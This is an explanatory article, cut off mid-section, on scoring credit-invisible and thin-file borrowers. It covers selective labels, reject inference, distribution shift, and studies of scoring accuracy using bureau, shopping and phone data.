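# What lending to credit-invisible borrowers teaches about deploying models outside their training data

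## Who are credit-invisible borrowers, and how does a lender score an applicant?

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. In the United States, the information comes mostly from three nationwide credit bureaus, companies that collect lenders' reports on who has borrowed, how much, and whether they paid on time. An adult with no record at a nationwide bureau is *credit invisible*, and one whose record is too thin or too old to produce a score is *unscored*. Both can apply for a loan, but the lender has to assess them with a model built on data from other people.

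The difficulty extends beyond these two groups. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so it trains its models on people whom an earlier rule approved, then uses those models to score everyone who applies. Prediction models in medicine, the courts and hiring often have a similar gap in their training data. Consumer credit is a good place to study this gap because lenders record whether each borrower meets the terms within a fixed period.

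### Adults without a score

The standard estimate, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is that 2.7% of US adults, or 7.0 million people, were credit invisible in December 2020 (Kambara and Luce, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). Another 9.8%, about 25 million, had a credit record but no score. Of all adults, 5.9% had a stale record with no recent activity, and 3.9% had too few accounts with enough payment history. Whether a record can be scored depends on the scoring model. The credit-scoring company FICO requires one account reported within the past six months and one at least six months old, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025).

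These figures replaced a widely cited set from 2015 that was based on an incomplete sample of credit records. The CFPB cannot directly count people without records, so it estimates the total number of credit records from a sample, subtracts that from the Census Bureau's count of adults, and treats the remainder as credit invisible. Any record missing from the sample therefore adds to the count of credit-invisible people. The 2015 sample left out records holding only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, which inflated the count.

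A smaller correction ran the other way. The 2015 report had accepted files containing nothing but inquiries, the traces of lenders looking someone up, as credit records. Removing them raised the 2010 estimate of adults with no record from 11.0% to 12.0%; the new sample then brought it down to 5.8%. Kambara and Luce give these shares of US adults:

| Estimate | No record | Unscored record | Scored record |
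|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as first published | 11.0% | 8.3% | 80.7% |
| 2010, without inquiry-only files | 12.0% | 7.4% | 80.7% |
| 2010, corrected | 5.8% | 12.7% | 81.6% |
| 2020 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 87.5% |

The correction barely changed the scored share for 2010. Most of the people it removed from the "no record" group had a record that didn't produce a score. Of the 8.3-percentage-point fall from the old 11.0% to the new 2.7%, 5.2 points are correction and only 3.1 are change over the decade. Jennifer Tescher of the nonprofit Financial Health Network concluded in American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* that people with a file but no score are "now more important to focus on".

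The number of these people is more certain than their demographics. The update gives no breakdown by group, and the familiar breakdowns all come from the 2015 report, which used a faulty sample. The CFPB said at the time that almost 30% of consumers in low-income neighborhoods were credit invisible, compared with 4% in upper-income ones, and that Black and Hispanic consumers were considerably more likely than White or Asian consumers to lack a record or a score. According to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, more than 10 million of the supposed 26 million credit invisibles were under 25. None of these figures is current evidence, and the age figure looks especially doubtful because the old sample treated people whose only debt was a deferred student loan as having no record, and those people tend to be young.

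Newer evidence is mostly qualitative. *The Market for Credit-Building* (Nair and Crawford, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, draws on roundtables with financial coaches and small lenders. The participants described young adults who had never borrowed, people over 55 who had paid off their debts and closed their accounts years ago, recent immigrants, and former prisoners whose files had emptied during a long sentence. The paper also reports that 25.1 million consumers, or 7.2%, had no score or no file at the end of 2025. Those two figures are inconsistent, because they imply a base of about 349 million people, far more than the number of adults in the country.

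### From application to outcome

Before a lender can predict default, it has to define it. Bureau scores predict the chance that a person falls 90 or more days behind on any obligation within 24 months, according to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* Banks that build their own models usually define default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) calls the resulting split into good and bad borrowers "inherently arbitrary". The default rate is the share of loans that meet the chosen definition within the chosen period, so it depends on both choices.

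The next step is to match features with outcomes. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes two snapshots of the same credit file, taken 24 months apart. The first supplies the features, and the second shows whether the person paid. A person with no repayment record between the two cannot be included in the data used to build the model. In FICO's published weights, payment history counts for 35% of a score, amounts owed for 30%, length of history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. Someone who has never borrowed has no data in any of these categories.

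Many lenders still turn features into a prediction with a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two of them from a public file of 150,000 borrowers. They cut each feature into bins and gave each bin a *weight of evidence*: the logarithm of the share of all repayers who fall in the bin, minus the logarithm of the share of all defaulters who do. In a first pass over monthly income, for instance, the lowest bin held 13.1% of repayers and 17.6% of defaulters, which gives a weight of −0.30. They then fitted a logistic regression to these weights. For three features it has the form

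p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

where p is the predicted probability of default, each x is the weight of evidence for the applicant's bin, and the fitting procedure chooses b and the w's to match the training data. Finally they rescaled the result so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment, with 600 as the starting point.

Their hand-built card has six features. Three are enough to score an invented applicant, with the other three left at zero points:

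| Feature | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 600 |
| Payments 30–59 days late in the past two years | 1 | −14 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 70% | −15 |
| Monthly income | 8,000 | +2 |
| Score | | 573 |

To convert the score to a probability, suppose 600 points means odds of repayment of 14 to 1, roughly the ratio of repayers to defaulters in the training data. This applicant scored 27 points lower, so the odds are 14 × 2^(−27/20), or about 5.5 to 1. The predicted probability of default is therefore 1 / (1 + 5.5), or about 15%. A lender that accepts predicted risks up to 10% would set its cutoff at 588 points and reject this applicant. Without the late payment, the same person would have scored 595 points, with a predicted risk just under 8%, and would have got the loan.

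After a year or two, the lender records whether an approved applicant repaid or defaulted, but it has no outcome to record for the applicant it rejected at 573 points. If the scorecard is right, about 85 in 100 people with that score would have repaid, but the lender can't check that figure or find out which of them would have. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that exist only for the cases an earlier decision selected.

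A missing outcome is a harder problem than a missing feature. About a fifth of the training records in Poretschkin and Naeven's file lacked an income. They put those people in a separate bin, found that 5.5% of them had defaulted, compared with 6.7% overall, and gave them two points. They could do this because every record included an outcome, whereas a lender has no outcomes for the applications it rejected.

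### Ranking, calibration and shift

One of the two tests of a scorecard is whether it ranks people in the right order of risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defaulters have predicted risks of 20% and 8%, and three repayers have 10%, 5% and 2%. The defaulter has the higher prediction in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The hand-built card reached 0.85 on the 30% of the file held back for testing, which is respectable for borrowers drawn from the same file as the ones in training. AUC can also make a model look better than it is when defaults are rare, so it helps to check how many of the people ranked as risky actually default.

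The other question is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. If a lender's predictions for a group of customers add up to five defaults over 12 months and fifteen occur, the scorecard is badly calibrated, even if it ranks them well. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, so halving all five predictions in the example above would leave it at 0.83, because the order would not change. A lender that approves the safest 60% of applicants can tolerate poor calibration for a while, but a lender that sets a cutoff at 10% risk or prices loans by risk needs accurate probabilities. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tests separately whether credit models' rankings transfer to new data and whether their probabilities fit it.

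Both can fail on new data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases a lender uses it for. If x is an applicant's recorded features and y is the outcome, the probability of seeing a given x and y together is P(x) × P(y given x), and either factor can change.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of applicants, while people with the same recorded features repay as before. In Poretschkin and Naeven's income table, 8.8% of the lowest earners and 4.4% of the highest earners defaulted. A lender drawing equally on these two groups would see a default rate of 6.6%. If an advertising campaign made four in five of its borrowers low earners, the rate would rise to 7.9% even though neither group's behavior had changed. A model that had estimated each group's risk correctly would still be correct, but its estimate for a group with few people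 in the training data is a guess.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y given x), meaning that people with the same recorded features repay differently. The CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* describes a large example from the pandemic. Aid payments and forced savings raised average credit scores sharply, and lenders, who also loosened their standards a little, made riskier loans than the scores suggested. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise* (2023) began with the suspicion that people with high scores after the pandemic were less financially stable than people with such scores in other periods. FOX6's *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that credit card and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed like loans to people with scores 25 points lower, and car loans like those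 to people with scores 10 points lower.

Whether such an episode counts as concept shift depends on what the lender records. If the score is the only feature, the episode is concept shift, because a score of 700 no longer predicts the same likelihood of repayment. A lender that had also recorded aid payments could have described much of the episode as a change in who was applying. Published examples can be similarly ambiguous. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classifies rising wages as covariate shift, in which an old rule linking income to credit rating gradually stops working. But the rule would still work for people earning 5,000 a month if they repaid as before. It fails because an income of 5,000 no longer indicates the same financial position, which makes this a case of concept shift.

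Both kinds of shift can occur together. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) examined monthly credit data on a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. The outcome was a 30-day payment delay in the following three months. The features drifted from the start. After February 2020, changes in the outcomes accounted for a larger share of the total shift, possibly because of the pandemic's economic effects.

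### Three groups missing from the repayment data

The people whose repayment a lender never sees are missing for different reasons, and the lender holds different information about each.

A lender knows a good deal about rejected applicants, since they filled in the form and it usually pulled their credit file, but it doesn't know whether they would have repaid. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 33% of adults had applied for credit during the year, and a third of those were denied or offered less than they had requested. Among Black applicants the figure was 54%, more than twice the rate for White applicants, so this group is not a random sample of applicants. Its size also changes over time. The rejection rate reached 24.8% in October 2025, a record for the New York Fed's survey, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit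 access tick upward*, and had fallen to 16.1% by June 2026, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026).

For people who cannot be scored, lenders lack both features and repayment outcomes, although they can look for substitute features such as bank-account data. Some of these people do get loans, but they are not representative of the group. FICO examined people whose files held collections or adverse public records but no credit account, and found that only 18.8% had any repayment to observe over the next 24 months. Lenders had probably "cherry picked" them, as FICO put it, by verifying substantial income or assets or by offering tightly controlled products such as secured cards. A score built on them would make the other 81.2% look safer than they are. FICO has a commercial stake in what counts as a sound score, and it inferred the cherry-picking rather than observing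 it, but missing outcomes for four in five people are a large gap even if that inference is wrong.

A lender may have no data on people who never apply. Most adults don't apply in any given year, many because they don't want a loan. Others expect to be refused. The New York Fed calls them discouraged borrowers, and *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans* (Tanzi, 2025) reports that they made up 8.5% of consumers in early 2025. *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards* reports that 43% of people without an active credit card have never applied for one. PYMNTS, which published it, interprets this as self-screening, though the figure must include people who are happy without a card.

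The groups overlap. An unscored person who applies and is rejected belongs to two of them, as does a credit-invisible person who never applies. Membership also depends on what the lender does. Once it advertises that it accepts people without a score, some people who had not applied before will do so, and its model will have to score kinds of people who appear in neither its approved loans nor its rejected applications.

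## Why do a lender's own records mislead it about applicants it has never approved?

For each applicant, a lender records a set of features, x, and a decision, A, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The outcome of the loan, y, is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Rejected applicants also have a y, since each would have either repaid or defaulted, but the lender sees y only when A = 1.

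Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the name "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would skip the next hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. They were especially concerned with "unobservables", facts that influence both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the data. Doctors who confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test have a similar problem, which medical statisticians call verification bias.

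A lender can easily make the mistake of recording rejected applicants as if they had repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) defines the recorded outcome as A × y, where A is 1 if the applicant was approved and y is 1 if the applicant defaults. The result is 0 for an approved applicant who repaid and also for anyone the lender rejected. The lender can tell the two apart if it keeps A in the file. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical studies that lose this distinction by counting every untested patient as healthy.

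What the lender wants is P(y = 1 given x), the chance that an applicant with features x would default. But as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, a model trained on observed outcomes estimates something else, P(y = 1 given x, A = 1), which is the default rate among people with those features whom somebody chose to approve. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, write out how the two are related:

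P(y = 1 given x) = P(y = 1 given x, A = 1) × P(A = 1 given x) + P(y = 1 given x, A = 0) × P(A = 0 given x)

The lender can estimate the shares of applicants it approved and rejected, and the default rate among those it approved. It has no data on the default rate among those it rejected, P(y = 1 given x, A = 0). How much this matters depends on how the lender decided whom to reject.

### How outcomes go missing

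The statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin sorted missing data by cause, and credit researchers have taken over their terms.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if P(A = 1 given x, y) = P(A = 1), which means that approval does not depend on anything about the applicant. For this to hold, a lender would have to approve loans by lottery. The approved applicants would then be a fair sample of everyone who applied. No lender runs its whole business this way, though a few have approved a small random batch to learn from it.

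Outcomes are *missing at random*, a confusingly similar name for a much weaker condition, if P(A = 1 given x, y) = P(A = 1 given x). Approval may depend on the recorded features as heavily as the lender likes, but it says nothing more about repayment. A lender meets this condition if it lets a scorecard decide every case and keeps every feature the scorecard used. Bayes' rule shows why the condition is so useful:

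P(y = 1 given x, A = 1) = P(y = 1 given x) × P(A = 1 given x, y = 1) / P(A = 1 given x)

When outcomes are missing at random, the last two terms cancel, so the default rate among approved applicants with features x is the right rate for all applicants with those features.

A lender's records can show how often a kind of applicant defaults only if the lender has approved some applicants of that kind. Statisticians call this condition overlap, meaning that the probability of approval, P(A = 1 given x), is above zero for every kind of applicant. A strict cutoff violates it. The lender with a cutoff of 588 points rejected everyone who scored 573, so it has no default rate for them, and a model trained on its loans can only extrapolate from higher scores. Banasik and Crook describe two resulting problems. If the lender turned down every unemployed applicant, a new model cannot use unemployment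 as a feature, because nobody in its training data is unemployed. A straight line may also fit the approved applicants well but miss a curve that begins below the cutoff. De-Arteaga and colleagues think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, since the cases that people find easiest to turn away never appear in the data.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* if P(A = 1 given x, y) ≠ P(A = 1 given x), so that approval still depends on repayment after accounting for the recorded features. This happens when the decision depended on something that helps predict repayment but is missing from x. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) give manual overrides as one cause in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. A British lender's staff might reject an applicant with a county court judgment for debt even though the scorecard passed them, and the next model's features might not include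 the judgment. A lender can also lose a feature because of a new privacy rule or a change of data supplier, and its old approvals will still reflect that feature. Rambachan and colleagues add the applicant's own choice. A loan exists only if the applicant accepts the terms, and people who decline may know something about their finances that the lender doesn't. Someone who declines because of a better offer elsewhere is probably a good risk, so this selection can make the recorded default rate too high.

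Banasik and Crook find that whether rejected applicants' outcomes are missing at random depends on the new model's features as much as on the old decisions. If staff overrode the old scorecard for a reason that the lender recorded and gives to the new model, the outcomes are still missing at random. If the new model omits one of the old scorecard's features, the outcomes may not be missing at random, even if the lender always followed that scorecard.

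A lender therefore has trouble meeting both conditions at once. If it follows a scorecard strictly, outcomes are missing at random, but it approves nobody below the cutoff. If it gives staff discretion, they approve some people below the cutoff, but for reasons that may not be on file. The problem is especially severe for applicants with little or no credit history, because x is nearly empty for them and whoever approves the loan has to rely on something else. FICO suspected this of the lenders that had "cherry picked" borrowers without a credit account.

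### A loan officer who knows more than the file

Suppose 400 people with identical recorded features apply for a loan. A loan officer meets each applicant and notices something that never gets written down, perhaps how readily the applicant explains a gap in employment. This sign is good for 200 applicants, 10% of whom would default, and bad for the other 200, 50% of whom would default. The officer approves only the first 200.

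| What the officer noticed | Applicants | Decision | Would default | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sign | 200 | Approve | 20 (10%) | 20 |
| Bad sign | 200 | Reject | 100 (50%) | None |
| All | 400 | | 120 (30%) | 20 of 200 loans (10%) |

In the lender's records, people with these features default 10% of the time. Their true default rate is 30%, the average of 10% for the half who were approved and 50% for the half who were rejected. The outcomes are missing not at random, because the officer approved 180 of the 280 people who would have repaid (64%) but only 20 of the 120 who would have defaulted (17%), even though all 400 had the same features x.

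Now the lender replaces the officer with a model trained on these loans. The model can't distinguish between the 400 applicants, so it predicts a 10% risk of default for each. If the lender accepts risks up to 10%, it approves all 400 and expects 40 defaults, but 120 default.

More data of the same kind would not help. After ten years of the officer's decisions, the lender would have ten times as many loans and a very precise estimate of 10%. That estimate is correct for applicants the officer would approve, and it would remain a good forecast for them as long as the officer kept the job. The error comes from applying it to the other 200 applicants.

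Recording the officer's impression would partly help. If the sign were a recorded feature, the outcomes would be missing at random, and the model would correctly predict 10% for people with a good sign. It would still have no loans to learn from for people with a bad sign, but the lender would at least know that its data didn't cover them.

### Testing a model on approved applicants

The usual check on a model is to test it on data held back from training, but here that does not show how the model will perform on applicants the officer rejected, because the officer approved every loan in the test. Suppose the lender trains on 140 of the officer's 200 loans and tests on the other 60. The model predicts six defaults, and about six occur, so it passes. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different splits, has the same defect.

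Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose rejected applicants also had known outcomes to see how far off such a test can be. They calculated the default rate among the applicants a scorecard ranked safest, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%. This rate appeared to be about 1.4% when they tested the scorecard on previously approved applicants, but it was about 21% on a representative sample of applicants.

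Approval in this simulation depended only on recorded features, so outcomes were missing at random, but the test still failed. Missing at random guarantees the right default rate for each kind of applicant the lender has approved, but the approved group can still contain a larger share of safe applicants than the full pool. The safest third of people who have already passed a scorecard are therefore much safer than the safest third of everyone who applies. The error was about as large when the researchers let a feature hidden from the model override some of the decisions. Much of the error came from the simulated market, where only 30% of applicants were good risks, and a bank with mostly reliable customers should expect a smaller one. But at Monedo, an online lender whose Spanish loans the same paper examines, the default rate was 39% among approved applicants and 66% in a randomly approved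 sample. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, by Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, used a nationally representative sample of US credit records and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts.

When a scorecard is tested only on approved applicants, the default rate is nearly always too low, provided the old approval rule was better than chance. The AUC is less predictable. Kozodoi and colleagues write that such a test will overestimate a scorecard's performance, but Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, found the opposite for AUC. They built a scorecard on 20,000 unsecured personal loans from a large UK bank and tested it on another 22,000, where its AUC was 0.681. When they kept only the 80% of test cases that the scorecard rated best, as a lender using it would have done, the AUC fell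 to 0.633. This removed the applicants who were easiest to identify as risky, and those left were more alike and so harder to rank.

The AUC can rise instead if the old decisions removed cases that the model ranks badly. This happens if the loan officer in the example also considers a second group of 400 applicants, whose recorded features are somewhat worse. Half of them show a good sign and default 30% of the time, and the other half show a bad sign and default 50% of the time. The officer again approves only those with a good sign. A model that sees just the recorded features can only rank the second group as riskier than the first. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.55 among all 800 applicants and 0.66 among the 400 approved. The AUC is higher among the approved because the officer had already removed the model's worst mistakes, the 100 people in the first group who looked safe on paper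 but would have defaulted.

A lender cannot correct for this by lowering its AUC estimate by a few points, because it doesn't know whether the estimate is too high or too low. On Monedo's loans, Kozodoi and colleagues found that AUC estimates from approved applicants were typically off by about 0.12, a quarter of the difference between guessing and a perfect ranking.

One might hope that the error would at least be the same for two models tested on the same people, so that the comparison between them was fair. Hand and Adams show that it isn't. Their second scorecard used 15 features where the old one used six, and it was slightly worse on the full test set. On the selected 80% it was clearly better:

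| AUC | Old scorecard | New scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| All test cases | 0.681 | 0.676 |
| The 80% the old scorecard rated best | 0.633 | 0.661 |

Approving applicants with the old scorecard removes everyone who scored below its cutoff, but it removes low scorers on the new scorecard only to the extent that the two scorecards agree. Here the correlation between their scores was just 0.37. Hand and Adams also simulated pairs of scorecards built to be equally good, and the new one looked better every time. Its apparent advantage grew as the cutoff rose and as the correlation fell. The real-data example was only an illustration, and they describe the effect in it as small, but a lender that trusted the second row would pay for new software and staff training and get a slightly worse model.

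Unrecorded reasons behind the loans can also distort comparisons between groups of customers. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they assumed there were no such reasons, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower incomes. They then calculated how strong the reasons would have to be for the difference to disappear across all applications. The loan data don't show whether they were that strong, so answering that requires a judgment about the bank.

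### Why nothing looks wrong

If the officer's hunches about the 400 applicants had been worthless, the 200 rejected people would have defaulted at 10%, like the people who were approved. The lender's records would still show 400 applications with identical features, 200 approvals and 20 defaults. But approving everyone would lead to 40 defaults in this case and 120 in the original one. The lender can't tell from those records which case it is in, because any formula applied to them gives the same answer for both.

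If a lender approved only half of the applicants with identical features, something outside the file influenced its decisions. The records don't show whether it was related to repayment, and Kozodoi and colleagues accept that in practice it is difficult to tell whether outcomes are missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows formally that the available data are enough to work out what an algorithm could achieve if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. For a decision-maker who may have seen more than the algorithm, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

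The lender's routine checks look normal. Each month it compares predicted with actual default rates, and both are about 10%. The AUC and the mix of applicants are steady. These checks are accurate, but they describe the model's performance on people the officer approved. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core difficulty is that evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve. A lender tests a model because it is considering changing how it approves loans, but the test results hold only under its current approval process.

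The lender also learns about the extra defaults late. Suppose it receives 400 of these applications every month, drops the officer in January and defines default as three missed payments within a year. It can't record any defaults until about April, when it has already made about 1,200 loans. By the time the January loans have run their full year, it has made 4,800, with 1,440 defaults to expect from them instead of 480. Every one of these applicants is behaving just as they would have under the old rule, but the default rate for people with the same recorded features has gone from 10% to 30%. That looks like concept shift, and the lender might well blame the economy.

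## How well can people with little or no credit history be scored?

The loan officer's 400 applicants looked identical because their files left out something that predicted repayment. A short credit history leaves out a great deal, so people with very different risks can have similar files. A lender can try to learn more from the same records with a better model, or look for other data about the applicant. Researchers have tried both, but few could observe how people whom lenders normally reject would have repaid.

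### Less accurate scores for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well a standard credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups of US mortgage applicants. They used the credit bureau TransUnion's records on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They counted someone as an applicant if a mortgage lender had checked their credit record, and as rejected if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This gave them 20.3 million approved and 27.4 million rejected applicants, though some of those counted as rejected must have changed their minds about moving. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed applicants as low-income if the bureau's estimate of their income fell in the bottom quarter.

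A credit bureau can see how a rejected mortgage applicant repays a car loan or a credit card. Blattner and Nelson therefore counted applicants as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on a loan other than a mortgage within 24 months of applying. About 91% of the rejected applicants had a credit account during that time. Of those, 36% fell 90 days behind on an account, compared with 9.5% of approved applicants.

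Default on other loans is an imperfect guide to default on a mortgage. Among people who did get a mortgage, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another loan were also delinquent on the mortgage, compared with about 4% of everyone else. Still, using only the other loans to identify mortgage delinquencies misses 65% of them. The method also can't be used for people with no other loan. Since every applicant in the data had a credit file, the study covers people with thin files but not credit-invisible people.

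The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. This means that when one applicant who defaulted is compared with one who repaid, the score ranks the defaulter as the safer borrower 13.7% of the time among non-minority applicants and 19.5% of the time among minority applicants.

### A bad model or bad data?

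One possible cause is a badly fitted model. US law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score, so the same formula must be used for everyone, and it will fit minority applicants poorly if the same record means something different for them. Minority applicants also make up a smaller share of the training data, so errors in their scores count for less when the model is fitted. Blattner and Nelson call problems of this kind *modeling bias*. They use *data bias* when the records contain too little information about some people, which refitting the model cannot fix.

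To tell the two apart, they built their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 features from the credit file. They tried giving each group its own model, and they tried reweighting the training data so that both groups counted equally. If modeling bias were the cause, these changes should have narrowed the gap. Their most accurate method, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, gave these results:

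| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore, same test sample | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One new model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The new model ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked non-minority ones. But it helped both groups about as much, and the two changes meant to address modeling bias did little to narrow the accuracy gap between them. The results by income were similar, with the gap staying between 0.074 and 0.077.

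Differences between the files explain more of the gap in accuracy. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had seriously defaulted before, who were also about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. They calculated how large the gap would be if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type, so that only the mix of files differed. The mix accounted for 46% of the gap between minority and non-minority applicants and 53% of the gap between income groups.

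The rest of the gap is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Among those with thin files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants, so a first default is harder to predict for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson considered whether some of these people had earlier trouble with payday loans, which ordinary bureaus usually don't record, but adding payday-loan records to their models did not reduce the gap. They found some support for another explanation, that minority and low-income households have less stable incomes. If that is right, a longer credit history would not close this part of the gap.

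### What more precise scores would change

A group's AUC can be lower because its scores are noisier or because its members have similar risks. The second effect lowered the AUC of the UK bank's scorecard once the riskiest applicants were gone. To separate the two effects, and to estimate how much harm the noise does, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. Each applicant has a true level of creditworthiness. The lender sees a credit score and a bundle of other information, and each of these two signals equals the true level plus a random error. The lender combines the signals with the average for the applicant's group, giving more weight to whatever is more precise.

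A simplified example with one signal shows why noise matters. Suppose the group's average is 1, the lender's cutoff is 3, and an applicant whose true level is 4 gets a signal of 4. If the signal is precise enough for the lender to give it 90% of the weight, the lender's estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and it approves the loan. If the signal is noisier and gets only half the weight, the estimate is 2.5, and the lender rejects the same applicant. Noisy scores can therefore shut out good applicants from a group with a low average even when the scores are right on average.

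Fitting the model required the default rate among borrowers who only just qualified. Banks lend more freely shortly before a regulatory examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas, so defaults on the extra loans provide an estimate of that rate. The estimate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers, with wide margins of error.

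In the fitted model, minority applicants' true risks are less spread out than those of non-minority applicants, and their scores are also much noisier, with an error standard deviation 2.2 times as large. For low-income applicants, the error standard deviation is only about 1.2 times as large as for higher-income applicants, even though AUC differs more by income than by minority status.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone and nobody's actual risk changed. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants, closing almost half the gap. For low-income applicants it rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, compared with 53.5% for higher-income applicants. More precise information doesn't always lead to more approvals, because it also shows that some applicants are riskier than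 they looked.

The simulation also counts wrong decisions, meaning those that differ from what the lender would do if it knew each applicant's true default risk. Both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals became rarer for minority applicants. However, the two error rates for non-minority applicants are swapped between the scenarios even though nothing about their scores changed, so one set of labels in the paper's table is probably wrong. This makes the exact figures hard to use. The paper's conclusion that lenders' other information already protects disadvantaged applicants from wrongful rejection depends on the same labels.

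### Shopping traces

The simulation assumes that scores become more precise, but a real lender needs extra information to make them so. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture retailer that ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, which amounts to a short loan. Their data covered 270,399 purchases from October 2015 to December 2016, including 15,591 by customers with too little credit history for a score. A customer who still hadn't paid after three reminders was in default.

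The retailer recorded ten facts about each visit, including the type of device, the time of day, the email provider and how the customer had reached the site. Some of these facts helped predict default. Among customers with a credit score, 2.14% of orders from phones ended in default, compared with 0.74% from desktop computers. The rate was 5.09% for the 1% or so of customers who mistyped their email address.

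For customers with a credit score, a model using only these traces had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for the score alone and 0.736 for the two together. In the 2020 published version, Berg and colleagues describe the traces as matching the score. The traces worked about as well for customers without a score. On purchases left out of the fitting, the model's AUC was 0.688 for unscored customers and 0.683 for scored ones.

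All these figures come from customers whom the retailer allowed to buy on invoice. It refused anyone whose predicted default risk was above 10%, and its predictions already used the traces. It was much stricter with some groups, accepting only about one in ten new customers without a score who placed orders above €1,100 or whom its first credit bureau didn't know. The traces might rank those it rejected just as well, but an AUC for accepted customers can't show that.

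A change in the retailer's rules offers rare evidence about the kind of customers it later rejected. Until October 19, 2015, it accepted 96.7% of orders between €100 and €1,100 from new customers whom its first bureau knew, and rejected only those with signs of fraud or a recent bankruptcy. The default rate was 2.54%. It then began using the credit score and the traces, accepted 90.0% of such orders, and the default rate fell to 1.19%. Per 1,000 orders placed, there were about 25 defaults before the change and 11 after. If the customers were otherwise alike, the 67 newly rejected orders would have led to about 14 defaults, a rate of roughly 21%, so the new rule excluded customers who were much riskier on average than those it accepted. Because the retailer added the score and the traces at the same time, the comparison can't show how much the traces contributed.

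The retailer already used the score for larger orders and for customers unknown to the first bureau, so in these cases it added only the traces. The default rate among those it accepted fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share it accepted stayed at about 40%. This is better evidence that the traces help, but the retailer never learned how the other 60% would have paid.

### Phone records

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) uses outcomes for a wider range of people. A phone company in South America was moving customers from prepaid service to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit. To find out how risky different customers were, it offered the change to people across the whole range of credit histories. Of the 7,068 who accepted, 15% had no bureau record and 41% had close to the worst possible bureau score. A lender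 that relied on the bureau would have turned many of them away. Overall, 11% of those who accepted defaulted, defined as paying more than 15 days late.

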